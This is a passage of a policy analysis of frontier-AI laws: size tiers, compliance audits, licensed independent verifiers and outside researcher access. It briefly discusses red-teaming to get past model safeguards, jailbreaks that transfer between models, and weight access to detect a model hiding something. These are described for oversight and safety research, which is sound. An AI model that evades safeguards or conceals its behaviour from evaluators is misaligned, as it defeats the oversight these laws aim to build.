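| California SB 53 | Model report; incident reports in 15 days | Safety framework; risk summaries | $1 million per violation; large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Model report; incident reports in 72 hours | As California, plus disclosure statement and share of costs | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |
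| Illinois SB 315 | Model report; incident reports in 72 hours | As New York, plus annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Model report; incident reports in 72 hours | Safety framework, annual audit and registration; for the largest, assessment by an IVO | $1 million per violation per day; every frontier developer |

New York and Illinois both charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of running their AI safety laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the agency divided its costs equally, a developer with $510 million in revenue would pay as much as one with $50 billion. Legislators could prevent this by adding one sentence that ties the shares to revenue or AI spending.

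The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to every provider whose model presents systemic risk, whatever its turnover. The Act's recitals call for simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, but do not exempt them.

Relief under the EU's rules depends more on how a company builds and releases its model. A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence and makes its parameters public does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, and it loses the relief if the model presents systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become a provider is responsible only for the modification. These provisions help challengers that build on open models, but not those that train very large models of their own. The US laws have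 no equivalent exemption for open models.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill measures both revenue and spending. On the first day of each month, a developer calculates its total revenue and total spending over the previous 36 months, including its affiliates' figures.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
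| Frontier developer | No minimum | | No minimum |
| Large | More than $50 million | and | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | and | At least $10 billion |

A large developer must meet all the basic duties and also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the framework, and register with the Commerce Department. A very large developer must do all of this and retain an IVO to judge whether its safety practices are adequate, with a report at least every six months. King defends the division on grounds of cost, because checking that a company followed its own framework is much easier than judging whether the framework is good.

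A revenue limit of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' figure. But a developer enters a higher tier only if it also meets the spending condition.

That requirement protects challengers with large sales and modest research budgets. But as King points out, a research-stage company could spend well over $10 billion and still not count as very large, because it has no revenue. Such a company might even be the most likely to build something dangerous, since it does only research.

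### Four invented firms

Four hypothetical developers show how the tests differ. All four offer their models throughout the United States and the EU. The laboratory's $20 million is its first revenue, and the efficient firm has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Firm | Annual revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Largest model (operations) | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
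|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $20 billion | $30 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Large | Very large |
| Laboratory | $20 million | $12 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Challenger | $450 million | $1.5 billion | 1.5 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Large |
| Efficient firm | $2 billion | Any amount | 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |

The incumbent is in the top tier everywhere, as the drafters intended. The other results are less satisfactory.

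The House bill would impose lighter requirements on the laboratory than on the challenger, even though the laboratory has spent eight times as much and trained a larger model. The laboratory could plainly afford more. If a framework and audit cost $5 million a year, that would be a quarter of its revenue but only about 0.1% of its $4 billion annual spending. Revenue is a poor measure of ability to pay when investors fund a company's spending. The laboratory's tier also depends on when it earns its revenue. If it had earned $20 million in each of the three years, its $60 million total would have made it "large" under the bill, though still not "very large".

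The challenger's revenue is $50 million below the states' limit, so none of those states would require it to have a safety framework. Under the House bill, it would need both a framework and an audit. At the same hypothetical cost of $5 million, compliance would take about 1.1% of its revenue. That is noticeable but seems reasonable for a company with a model of that size, and it would not need the costlier IVO assessment.

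The efficient firm has no duties under any of the four US texts, despite its $2 billion in revenue, because its model is below the compute threshold. All four models were trained with more than 10^25 operations, so EU law presumes that they pose systemic risk.

King would classify a developer as very large if it crossed either the revenue limit or the spending limit. This would move the laboratory to the top tier and leave the challenger where it is. The laboratory would still fall short of the bill's revenue condition for large developers, but it would need a framework and an audit because very large developers must also meet every duty of the large tier.

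A drawback of King's rule is that it counts revenue unrelated to AI. Suppose a retailer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends $300 million on AI and trains one model just above 10^26 operations. Its grocery and clothing sales would put it in the top tier with the incumbent. The state laws already treat it as a large developer for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues warned California in their report that company-wide thresholds may not distinguish a firm's AI work from the rest of its business.

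Using AI spending alone would avoid both problems. The laboratory would count as very large, the challenger would count as large, and the retailer would have only the basic duties. Spending is harder to define than revenue, and the House bill's definition needs correcting because it includes money spent on security and evaluation. A developer spending $980 million would move into a higher tier if it spent another $30 million on safety testing. The bill could exclude security and evaluation spending.

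### Cliffs, and firms that stay below them

A size limit creates a cliff when a small increase in revenue brings a large increase in duties. For example, a developer at the states' revenue limit of $500 million might make a profit of 10%, or $50 million, before compliance costs. If crossing the limit costs $5 million a year, its profit falls to about $45 million and does not return to $50 million until its revenue reaches $550 million. With revenue between $500 million and $550 million, it would earn less than if it had stayed at the limit.

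For most AI companies this range is too narrow to matter. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would pass through it in about seven weeks, and it would be foolish to stop growing to save $5 million. Slower-growing firms have more reason to stay under the limit, as do firms that can do so by shifting the timing of their revenue, such as by delaying a contract from December to January. The states' calendar-year test makes this fairly easy. The bill's 36-month total is harder to manipulate, because a delayed contract still enters the total a few weeks later.

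Requiring both conditions makes avoidance easier, because a developer can escape a tier by staying below either one. A laboratory can spend any amount and remain outside the top tier as long as it earns no more than $5 billion in three years. It might gain this exemption unintentionally if it gives its products away or delays selling them for ordinary commercial reasons.

Legislators can use a phase-in period to make crossing a size threshold less abrupt. The House bill gives a newly large developer 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor, and Illinois allows the same time for the audit. California and New York have no such period, but they base size on the previous year's revenue, which has a similar effect. A company that passes $500 million in June knows it will become a large developer in January.

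Ninety days is short for a company that has never had an audit, especially if there are few qualified auditors. A year would be easier for challengers, but a frontier developer can release several models in that time. A sensible compromise would require the framework after 90 days and the first audit after a year. The framework mostly takes staff time, and an auditor needs a period of compliance to examine.

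A phase-in only delays the jump in costs that a company faces when it crosses the limit. Marginal duties make the jump smaller because, like income tax bands, they tie each extra cost to how far the company is above the limit. This approach is easiest to apply to regulatory fees. If the fee were 0.1% of three-year AI spending above $1 billion, the challenger would pay $500,000 and the incumbent $29 million. A developer $1 million over the limit would pay $1,000.

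Safety duties are harder to divide because a partial safety framework is not much use, but their depth and frequency can vary. A developer just above the limit might need an audit every second year, and a larger one every year. The House bill's middle tier works somewhat like this, with a compliance audit that falls between the basic duties and the full IVO assessment. The state laws have a single size limit, which is partly why they set it so high.

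### Affiliates and investors

Size limits would be easy to avoid if a large company could put its AI work in a subsidiary with no revenue. All four texts therefore count affiliates' figures too. California defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controlling owner with the developer, "directly or indirectly". New York and Illinois use the same words.

The House of Representatives bill seems to define an affiliate less well than California does. It describes an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled or jointly controlled by another, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its AI subsidiary directly, which is the simplest arrangement. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but copying California's wording would remove the doubt.

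None of these definitions covers an investor that doesn't control the developer. An incumbent could own 30% of a laboratory, supply all its chips and have first use of its models, and the laboratory could still count as small. Counting the revenue of any large shareholder would close this gap, but it would hurt real challengers, many of which need money from cloud and chip companies because frontier training is so expensive. A start-up shouldn't need a safety audit just because a minority shareholder sells a lot of chips.

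Disclosure would be less burdensome. The House bill, New York and Illinois require privately held large developers to name everyone who owns at least 5%, but developers in the bottom tier don't have to. So the regulator receives no list of owners from the small laboratories that an incumbent might be using to avoid the law. Asking every frontier developer for its main owners and computing suppliers would take little work, and would let the regulator look into the few suspicious cases. A limit based on AI spending also helps, because the laboratory's expensive research counts toward the limit no matter who pays for it.

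### Thresholds that can only rise

Any fixed limit will need changing. Inflation alone pushes smaller firms above a dollar limit, and better training methods let more capable models fall below a compute limit. Section 3(f) of the House bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the compute, revenue and spending limits by regulation, but only upwards. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, and any change takes at least 180 days to come into force.

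This is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary must set the limits to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are usually a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the efficient firm's model proved as dangerous as the incumbent's, the Under Secretary could conclude that the threshold was too high but could not lower it. King wants Congress to allow changes in both directions, and ideally to add dangerous benchmark scores as another trigger.

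There is a reasonable case for the one-way rule, since a challenger can plan around a limit that will never fall, and incumbents can't lobby the Commerce Department to extend expensive duties to their smaller rivals. That case is much stronger for the dollar limits than for the compute threshold. Congress could let the Under Secretary move the compute threshold either way and reserve any reduction in the dollar limits for itself. Efficient developers would then come under the law, with only the basic duties for small ones and the full set for rich ones.

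California allows changes in both directions, but slowly. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and only the legislature can act on the advice. The department must favor tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The bill's July 2025 version would have been faster because it let the Attorney General update the definition directly. However, adding poorly resourced developers would still have required new legislation, and the Attorney General could only have reported the danger and proposed a remedy.

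The EU's rules are the most flexible. The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, and a scientific panel can alert it to an individual model below the threshold that seems to pose systemic risk. This is the best way to cover a firm that builds a risky model with less compute, because the regulator doesn't have to bring in every other model of the same size. But it gives officials discretion, so a challenger firm would want written reasons and a right to contest the decision.

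### Dangerous models from small developers

Many people who want strong safety rules object to size tiers altogether, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company releases it. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. California's legislators acknowledged this risk in SB 53's findings and added that such models may need more legislation in future.

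Business groups have made the same argument. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told legislators that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They quoted the warning in Bommasani and colleagues' report that developer-level thresholds may miss key players such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The two technology associations have some of the largest technology companies as members, and those companies would not suffer if their smaller rivals had more duties, though that does not make the argument wrong. Anthropic, another large developer, instead supported the exemptions for smaller companies.

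DeepSeek is a weak example for this purpose, though. The company reports that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of California's compute threshold, so removing the revenue limit would not have brought V3 under SB 53. A lower compute threshold or a power to designate individual models might have.

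The usual reply is that basic duties can apply to every developer of a model above the compute threshold, while expensive duties apply only to large developers. All four US texts take this approach, which is sound in principle. Any company able to train such a model can easily afford the basic duties, but as the states have written them, those duties do very little for safety.

Under the state laws, the laboratory with $12 billion in spending can release its model with a report that lists the model's languages and intended uses but omits catastrophic risk. It must report critical incidents, but theft of the model or loss of control over it counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. The laboratory faces no civil penalty for ignoring its reporting duties, because all three states reserve those penalties for large developers. California does let the laboratory's safety staff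 sue over retaliation.

The House of Representatives bill sets stricter rules for its bottom tier. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as an incident, whether or not it causes harm. Penalties apply to frontier developers of every size, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any of their models that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

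The penalty could be too harsh for small firms. At the maximum of $1 million a day, filing one report 20 days late would cost the laboratory a year's revenue. A cap set as a percentage of AI spending would deter both the laboratory and the incumbent without ruining smaller firms over late paperwork.

One more basic duty would answer much of the safety objection. The law could require every frontier developer to state, before releasing a model, whether it had tested the model for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, what it found, and how it protects the weights. This would add little cost for a responsible company, which does such testing anyway, and it would give the regulator a reason to examine an untested model before the public gets it. Neither this duty nor the House bill's emergency power would cover the efficient firm's model, which is below the compute threshold.

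## Requiring audits by independent firms

A regulator can't easily tell from a developer's safety framework whether the company follows it. Several legislatures have therefore tried to make developers hire outside auditors. Audits cost challengers money and give a new group of private firms influence over the whole industry, so the design of audit requirements matters for competition as well as safety.

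An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework (compliance) or whether the framework is good enough to control the risks (adequacy). Suppose a framework promises that two biologists will spend an afternoon before each release trying to get the model to help with a pathogen. The auditor can check compliance from the biologists' notes alone, but judging adequacy requires deciding whether one afternoon is long enough to reveal anything useful, and it almost certainly isn't.

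A compliance audit is much cheaper than an audit of whether the developer's framework is adequate, but it rewards vague promises. A developer that promises "appropriate testing" will pass more easily than one that promises 200 hours of testing and completes 180. Lawmakers can limit this problem by setting minimum contents for the framework, or they can require the more expensive audit.

### What the existing texts require

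California twice came close to requiring audits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo an annual compliance audit starting in January 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary. The legislature later dropped audits from SB 53. Illinois is therefore the first to require them, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

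The Illinois General Assembly's act requires a large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Besides the framework, that section covers the duties to publish model reports, send the state summaries of internal risks and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it.

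The Illinois provision does not require the auditor to judge the quality of the developer's framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use. A developer would fail the audit for omitting one of these subjects but could pass with poor approaches to all ten.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit, in wording very close to that of Illinois. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess adequacy. The bill does more than Illinois to prevent empty frameworks, because the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for them and review those requirements every year.

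An earlier version was the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have made each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire one licensed IVO to verify both compliance and adequacy. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, described this as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois audit, with reviews twice a year.

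Splitting the two jobs was a clear improvement for challengers. A company with $600 million in revenue would have paid for the full assessment under the June draft, but under the July bill it would need at most the annual compliance audit, unless its AI spending and three-year revenue also put it in the top tier.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER IVO assessment | Anthropic's leaked draft |
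|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Compliance with the section on frameworks and reports | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of safety practices | Catastrophic risk from models and practices |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every 6 months | Every 180 days |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | Under Secretary, by licence | Nobody; evaluators certify themselves |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

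The rules for both compliance audits partly protect the auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Its report must name the staff who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. However, these rules don't clearly stop an auditor from selling the developer advice on how to write its framework and then auditing against that advice.

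Illinois also lets the developer black out parts of the audit report before state officials see it, since the Attorney General can request the report only "with redactions". The developer must describe and justify what it removed. The permitted reasons, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, are legitimate, but an official who doubts a redaction should be able to read the removed text. The House bill repeats this wording for compliance audits, although a separate clause tells developers to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of any document they redact. Congress should make clear that the separate clause prevails.

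### How an IVO would assess a developer

An IVO needs a licence before it can assess anyone. The applicant submits a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections, how it will keep its methods up to date, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

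Regulations would require IVOs to report where their money comes from and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would still have to decide what independence from the industry means for a firm whose customers are all AI companies. A strict definition might also exclude large accounting and consulting firms, which have the staff to do this work but sell many other services to the same developers.

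The developer then chooses a licensed IVO and must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in the report. This disclosure requirement is valuable because it prevents a developer from hiding something important and still getting a report that appears complete.

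The following deadlines run from the day the developer receives each of the IVO's reports.

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends the full report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections |
| 21 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary with its own report, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

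Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from negotiating over the final text before the government reads it. However, the bill doesn't forbid the IVO from showing the developer a draft, and the developer could get much of the report softened at that stage. Requiring the IVO to keep its drafts and the developer's comments, and to give them to the Under Secretary on request, would add little burden.

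If federal or participating state officials think a public redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it. An IVO that learns its earlier conclusions no longer hold must file a supplemental report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The procedure is weaker when the danger is serious but not imminent. The bill penalises a developer for failing to answer the IVO's recommendations, but it doesn't plainly penalise one that answers and declines to follow them. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase may refer only to corrections by the IVO. Fathom, which developed the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. A power to order specific corrections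 by a deadline, with a right of appeal, would fix most of this weakness.

### The difficulty of judging adequacy

The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the worst accident would cause $1 trillion in damage. If the IVO puts the chance of that accident at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If it puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The result changes at 5%, and nobody can yet measure the probability of such an accident accurately enough to say whether it is above or below that.

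Two honest and competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, partly because the science is immature. A developer free to choose its IVO can then pick the one whose assumptions suit it, without anyone behaving dishonestly. Congress could reduce this freedom by having the Under Secretary publish common assumptions for the most important risks, and by requiring each IVO to state the probabilities behind its conclusion.

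### Why the developer gets to choose

The freedom to choose comes from an idea called regulatory markets. King traces the FRONTIER Act's design to an April 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The two had published an earlier version in 2019. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Regulated companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.

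California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had an incentive to seek it because it gave them a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to be verified and protects the verifier, rather than the developer, from lawsuits. This is better for competition than SB 813, under which an incumbent could have bought a certificate and the legal defence that came with it, while a challenger that couldn't afford one would have remained fully exposed to lawsuits. The Act is also better for people harmed by a model, because they keep their claims against the company that built it.

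There is a reasonable case for competition between verifiers, since a single government inspectorate might fall behind the technology, and developers would have nowhere else to go if it was slow. King argues that developers will avoid an IVO known to be slow, incompetent or expensive, and that the threat of losing its licence will keep an IVO rigorous. Fathom similarly wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, and would have the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

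King's argument shows why verifiers would become quick and cheap, as their customers want, but not that they would become strict, since strictness mainly benefits the public. Their strictness would depend almost entirely on the licence. The government also couldn't test verifiers by their results, because catastrophes are too rare. If each of five developers had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the government would wait 20 years on average for the first one.

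### Anthropic's draft and the missing licence

The dispute over Anthropic's leaked draft bill was mainly about independent audits. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer as long as it did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) adds that evaluations would take place every 180 days.

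In these respects the draft closely resembles the FRONTIER Act, but it has no licence. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that auditors would "inevitably compete with each other" to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI objected that a federal system that displaces state laws should at least be able to evolve. The objection is sound, although AVERI, as an auditing group, would gain from high standards in its field.

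Mowshowitz thinks the stakes are even higher, because the evaluator a laboratory picks may be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory. If that evaluator is weak, officials won't know enough to use their other powers.

Anthony Cimino replied for Anthropic that the company would revise the draft's preemption language. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said Anthropic saw states keeping an important role in "standards for independent evaluators". This would let a state supply the standards that the federal text lacks. But it would be a poor substitute for a federal licence, because a challenger might have to find an auditor that met several states' standards. It is also a little surprising that Anthropic circulated a bill without the licence, since one of its co-founders helped to propose licensed private regulators.

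Bullock's criticism also applies to Illinois and the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act, where nobody licenses compliance auditors. The danger is smaller there because compliance is easier to check and a second auditor can repeat the work, but a cheap, undemanding auditor would still attract customers. A public register of auditors, with a power to remove those that do bad work, would be a proportionate response.

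### Making auditors less dependent on their clients

A licence helps most when the auditor has many clients. Suppose an IVO has N clients who each pay the same fee. If it writes a harsh report, there is a chance q that the client replaces it, which costs it one fee. If it writes a lenient report, there is a chance p that the regulator discovers this and revokes its licence, which costs it all N fees. Leniency pays when

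p < q / N

If q is 20%, an IVO with one client gains from leniency unless the chance of losing its licence is at least 20%. With five clients, a 4% chance is enough to deter it.

IVOs will have few clients. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the top tier at roughly five companies. If five IVOs shared them equally, each would depend on one developer for all its assessment income. If one IVO served all five, no single developer could threaten it as easily, but it would have no competitors and the regulator would be very reluctant to revoke its licence. IVOs could also earn income from compliance audits for smaller developers, which the bill does not forbid.

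A more direct remedy is for the regulator to assign the auditor, so that the developer can't shop for a lenient one or replace a strict one. But officials could assign a hostile auditor to a company they disliked, a reasonable fear for any developer that has quarrelled with the government. Choosing the auditor at random from a list of licensed firms removes most of that discretion. The law could let the developer reject one firm, to deal with conflicts of interest.

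With pooled fees, developers pay into a fund that the regulator runs, and the fund pays the auditors at fixed rates, so no developer pays its auditor directly. A pool can also make audits cheaper for challengers. Suppose a compliance audit costs $5 million each for an incumbent that has spent $30 billion on AI over three years and a challenger that has spent $1.5 billion. If they share the $10 million bill in proportion to that spending, the incumbent pays about $9.5 million and the challenger about $480,000. However, pooling fees does little to make auditors independent if developers still choose their own auditors.

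Good evidence supports combining these remedies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

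The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pollution also has a true value that a second auditor can measure, whereas two experts can honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. The result therefore supports reforming compliance audits more strongly than reforming IVO assessments. It suggests that conflicts of interest can corrupt an audit system even when auditors need official approval, as they did in Gujarat.

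The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the wording appears to let a different IVO carry it out. If the Under Secretary did this at random for, say, one assessment in five, IVOs would have a reason to be careful long before a catastrophe exposed any mistakes.

Rotation limits how long an auditor works with a client, which makes it harder for the two to grow close. US law makes the lead partner on a public company's financial audit step aside after five years, and EU law generally makes companies change their audit firm after ten. Changing partners is easy and inexpensive. Changing firms is harder with frontier AI, because a new IVO would need months to understand the developer's systems, and each firm that rotated would take its knowledge of one developer's secrets to a rival. With only two or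 three IVOs in the market, each would also soon return to a former client.

A fixed term would be more useful at first. If a developer had to keep its IVO for three years and could leave earlier only with the Under Secretary's consent, it couldn't dismiss the IVO over one harsh report. US public companies already have to disclose a change of auditor and any disagreements that preceded it. The House bill should add a similar disclosure rule for developers that change IVOs.

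The remaining remedy is liability, which the bill almost entirely removes. A licensed IVO can't be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Plaintiffs must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and they can't obtain documents from the IVO until a court has had the chance to dismiss the case. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the government's guidance can't be found liable for wilful misconduct. If an IVO's negligence contributed to a cyberattack that caused $1 billion in damage but injured nobody, the victims couldn't sue it.

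Some protection from liability is reasonable. An IVO with $20 million in annual revenue could never pay for a disaster on that scale, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Unlimited liability would drive out small verifiers first, perhaps leaving only firms large enough to absorb the risk. A cap would solve that problem without granting near-immunity. For example, an IVO could be liable for gross negligence up to ten times its annual assessment fee. An insurer could price that risk, and would have its own reason to check how carefully the IVO works.

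Licence revocation is the main penalty left. An IVO whose verified models prove unsafe can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer ignored. This is fair, but it encourages IVOs to list every deficiency they can think of. Developers would then spend time answering trivial points, and the important ones would be harder to see. Requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity would help.

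Random assignment from a licensed list does more than the other remedies to remove the conflict of interest, and it works well with a shared fund. If Congress still lets developers choose their auditors, it should at least add fixed terms, random repeat checks and capped liability.

### The market for auditors

An audit requirement works only if there are enough auditors. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them work for AI developers or used to. King expects IVOs to attract former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and experts from government safety institutes. The former engineers bring needed knowledge, but many will own shares in their old employer. The ban on financial interests covers the auditing firm but does not clearly extend to its staff. The audit report only has to disclose their conflicts. The law should require staff who own such shares to sell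 them or audit other companies instead.

Illinois legislators have given this market some time to develop. Capitol News Illinois reported that they amended the bill to move its effective date from 2027 to 2028. The House bill also protects very large developers, who don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed. But a newly large developer must hire a compliance auditor within 90 days, even if every competent one is busy.

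A shortage of auditors could hurt challengers most. Incumbents will already have relationships with the established auditors and can more easily pay higher prices. An incumbent might also ask its auditor not to work for rivals, which it could plausibly justify as protecting its secrets. Neither Illinois nor the House bill forbids such an agreement. Both should forbid it, require auditors to keep separate teams for competing clients, and extend the deadline for a developer that can show it could not find a qualified auditor.

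The government will also need its own expertise to judge the methods of firms that apply for licences. King wants Congress to invest in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could develop shared testing methods. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre, which would have overseen the IVOs. Shared methods would make it cheaper to start an auditing firm, because the firm wouldn't have to invent every test itself.

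Section 7 of the House bill requires an unusually direct review of competition in the market the bill would create. Within a year of enactment, and every year after that, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must count the licensed IVOs and assess their capacity, their independence from the AI industry and any barriers to entry. It must also recommend improvements.

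The first report will probably come too early to be very informative. If the Under Secretary took the full six months to write the licensing rules and issued the first licence three months later, no developer would have to hire an IVO until 21 months after enactment, but the report would be due at 12 months. More importantly, section 7 covers only IVOs, whose customers are the very largest developers, and not the compliance auditors that challengers must hire. Congress should add these auditors to the section and ask the office to report what audits cost developers of different sizes and how often developers change auditors after a critical report.

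## Giving outside researchers access to models

Under the laws described so far, the developer pays an auditor to answer the questions that the statute sets. Outside researchers can ask questions that legislators didn't think of, and the developer can't cancel their projects over embarrassing findings.

Giving outside researchers access to models helps safety because a developer's claims are more credible after independent researchers have tried to disprove them. It also helps competition. Without outside access, knowledge of how frontier models behave and fail stays inside the few firms that build them, and regulators, auditing firms and challengers can get it only by hiring from those firms. Published tests also give challengers safety methods that they would otherwise have to invent.

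Few laws give outside researchers a right to access models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. The government's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models.

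### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The public product, on the usual terms | Failures that any customer might meet |
| Research interface | Many automated queries, the model's written reasoning, sometimes the ability to fine-tune | Rare failures and some of their causes |
| Model without safeguards | A version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
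| Weights | The trained model itself | Internal signs that it is hiding something; how easily more training removes its safeguards |
| Internal records and staff | Test results, incident logs, data on unreleased models, interviews | Whether the developer does what it claims, and what happens before release |

Outside researchers need to run many queries to detect rare dangerous behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations, a researcher needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That would take 150 days with an ordinary account limited to 200 conversations a day, but could take an afternoon with an automated research interface.

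Testing a model without safeguards helps researchers find out whether it has dangerous knowledge. If the public version refuses 100 requests for help with a pathogen, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking it. If the model lacks the knowledge, the public is fairly safe even if the filter fails, but if the model has the knowledge, the public's safety depends on the filter.

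Internal records are the only way to learn about unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment because the developer's staff may already be using them. But a researcher who reads the developer's test results without access to the model still has to trust that the developer ran the tests properly.

### Protecting researchers from lawsuits and account bans

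Safety researchers often have to try to get around a model's safeguards, but developers' terms of service commonly forbid this. If a researcher tries, the developer may close their account during the study or threaten legal action.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close the researcher's account. They consider it most important that the company not have sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic had both kept that discretion.

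A legislature could make good-faith research a defence to any claim based on a developer's terms of service, and let courts decide what good faith means. It could also require the developer to restore a researcher's suspended account within a few days or give a reason for not doing so. The defence shouldn't cover someone who uses a flaw to attack other people or keeps customers' data.

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at every major developer, and a shared centre to pass each report to everyone it affects. The centre would matter most to small developers. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, often works on several companies' models. A researcher who finds one will probably tell the largest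 developer first, and a small developer with no reporting address may learn of it only when someone uses it on its model.

### Two European models

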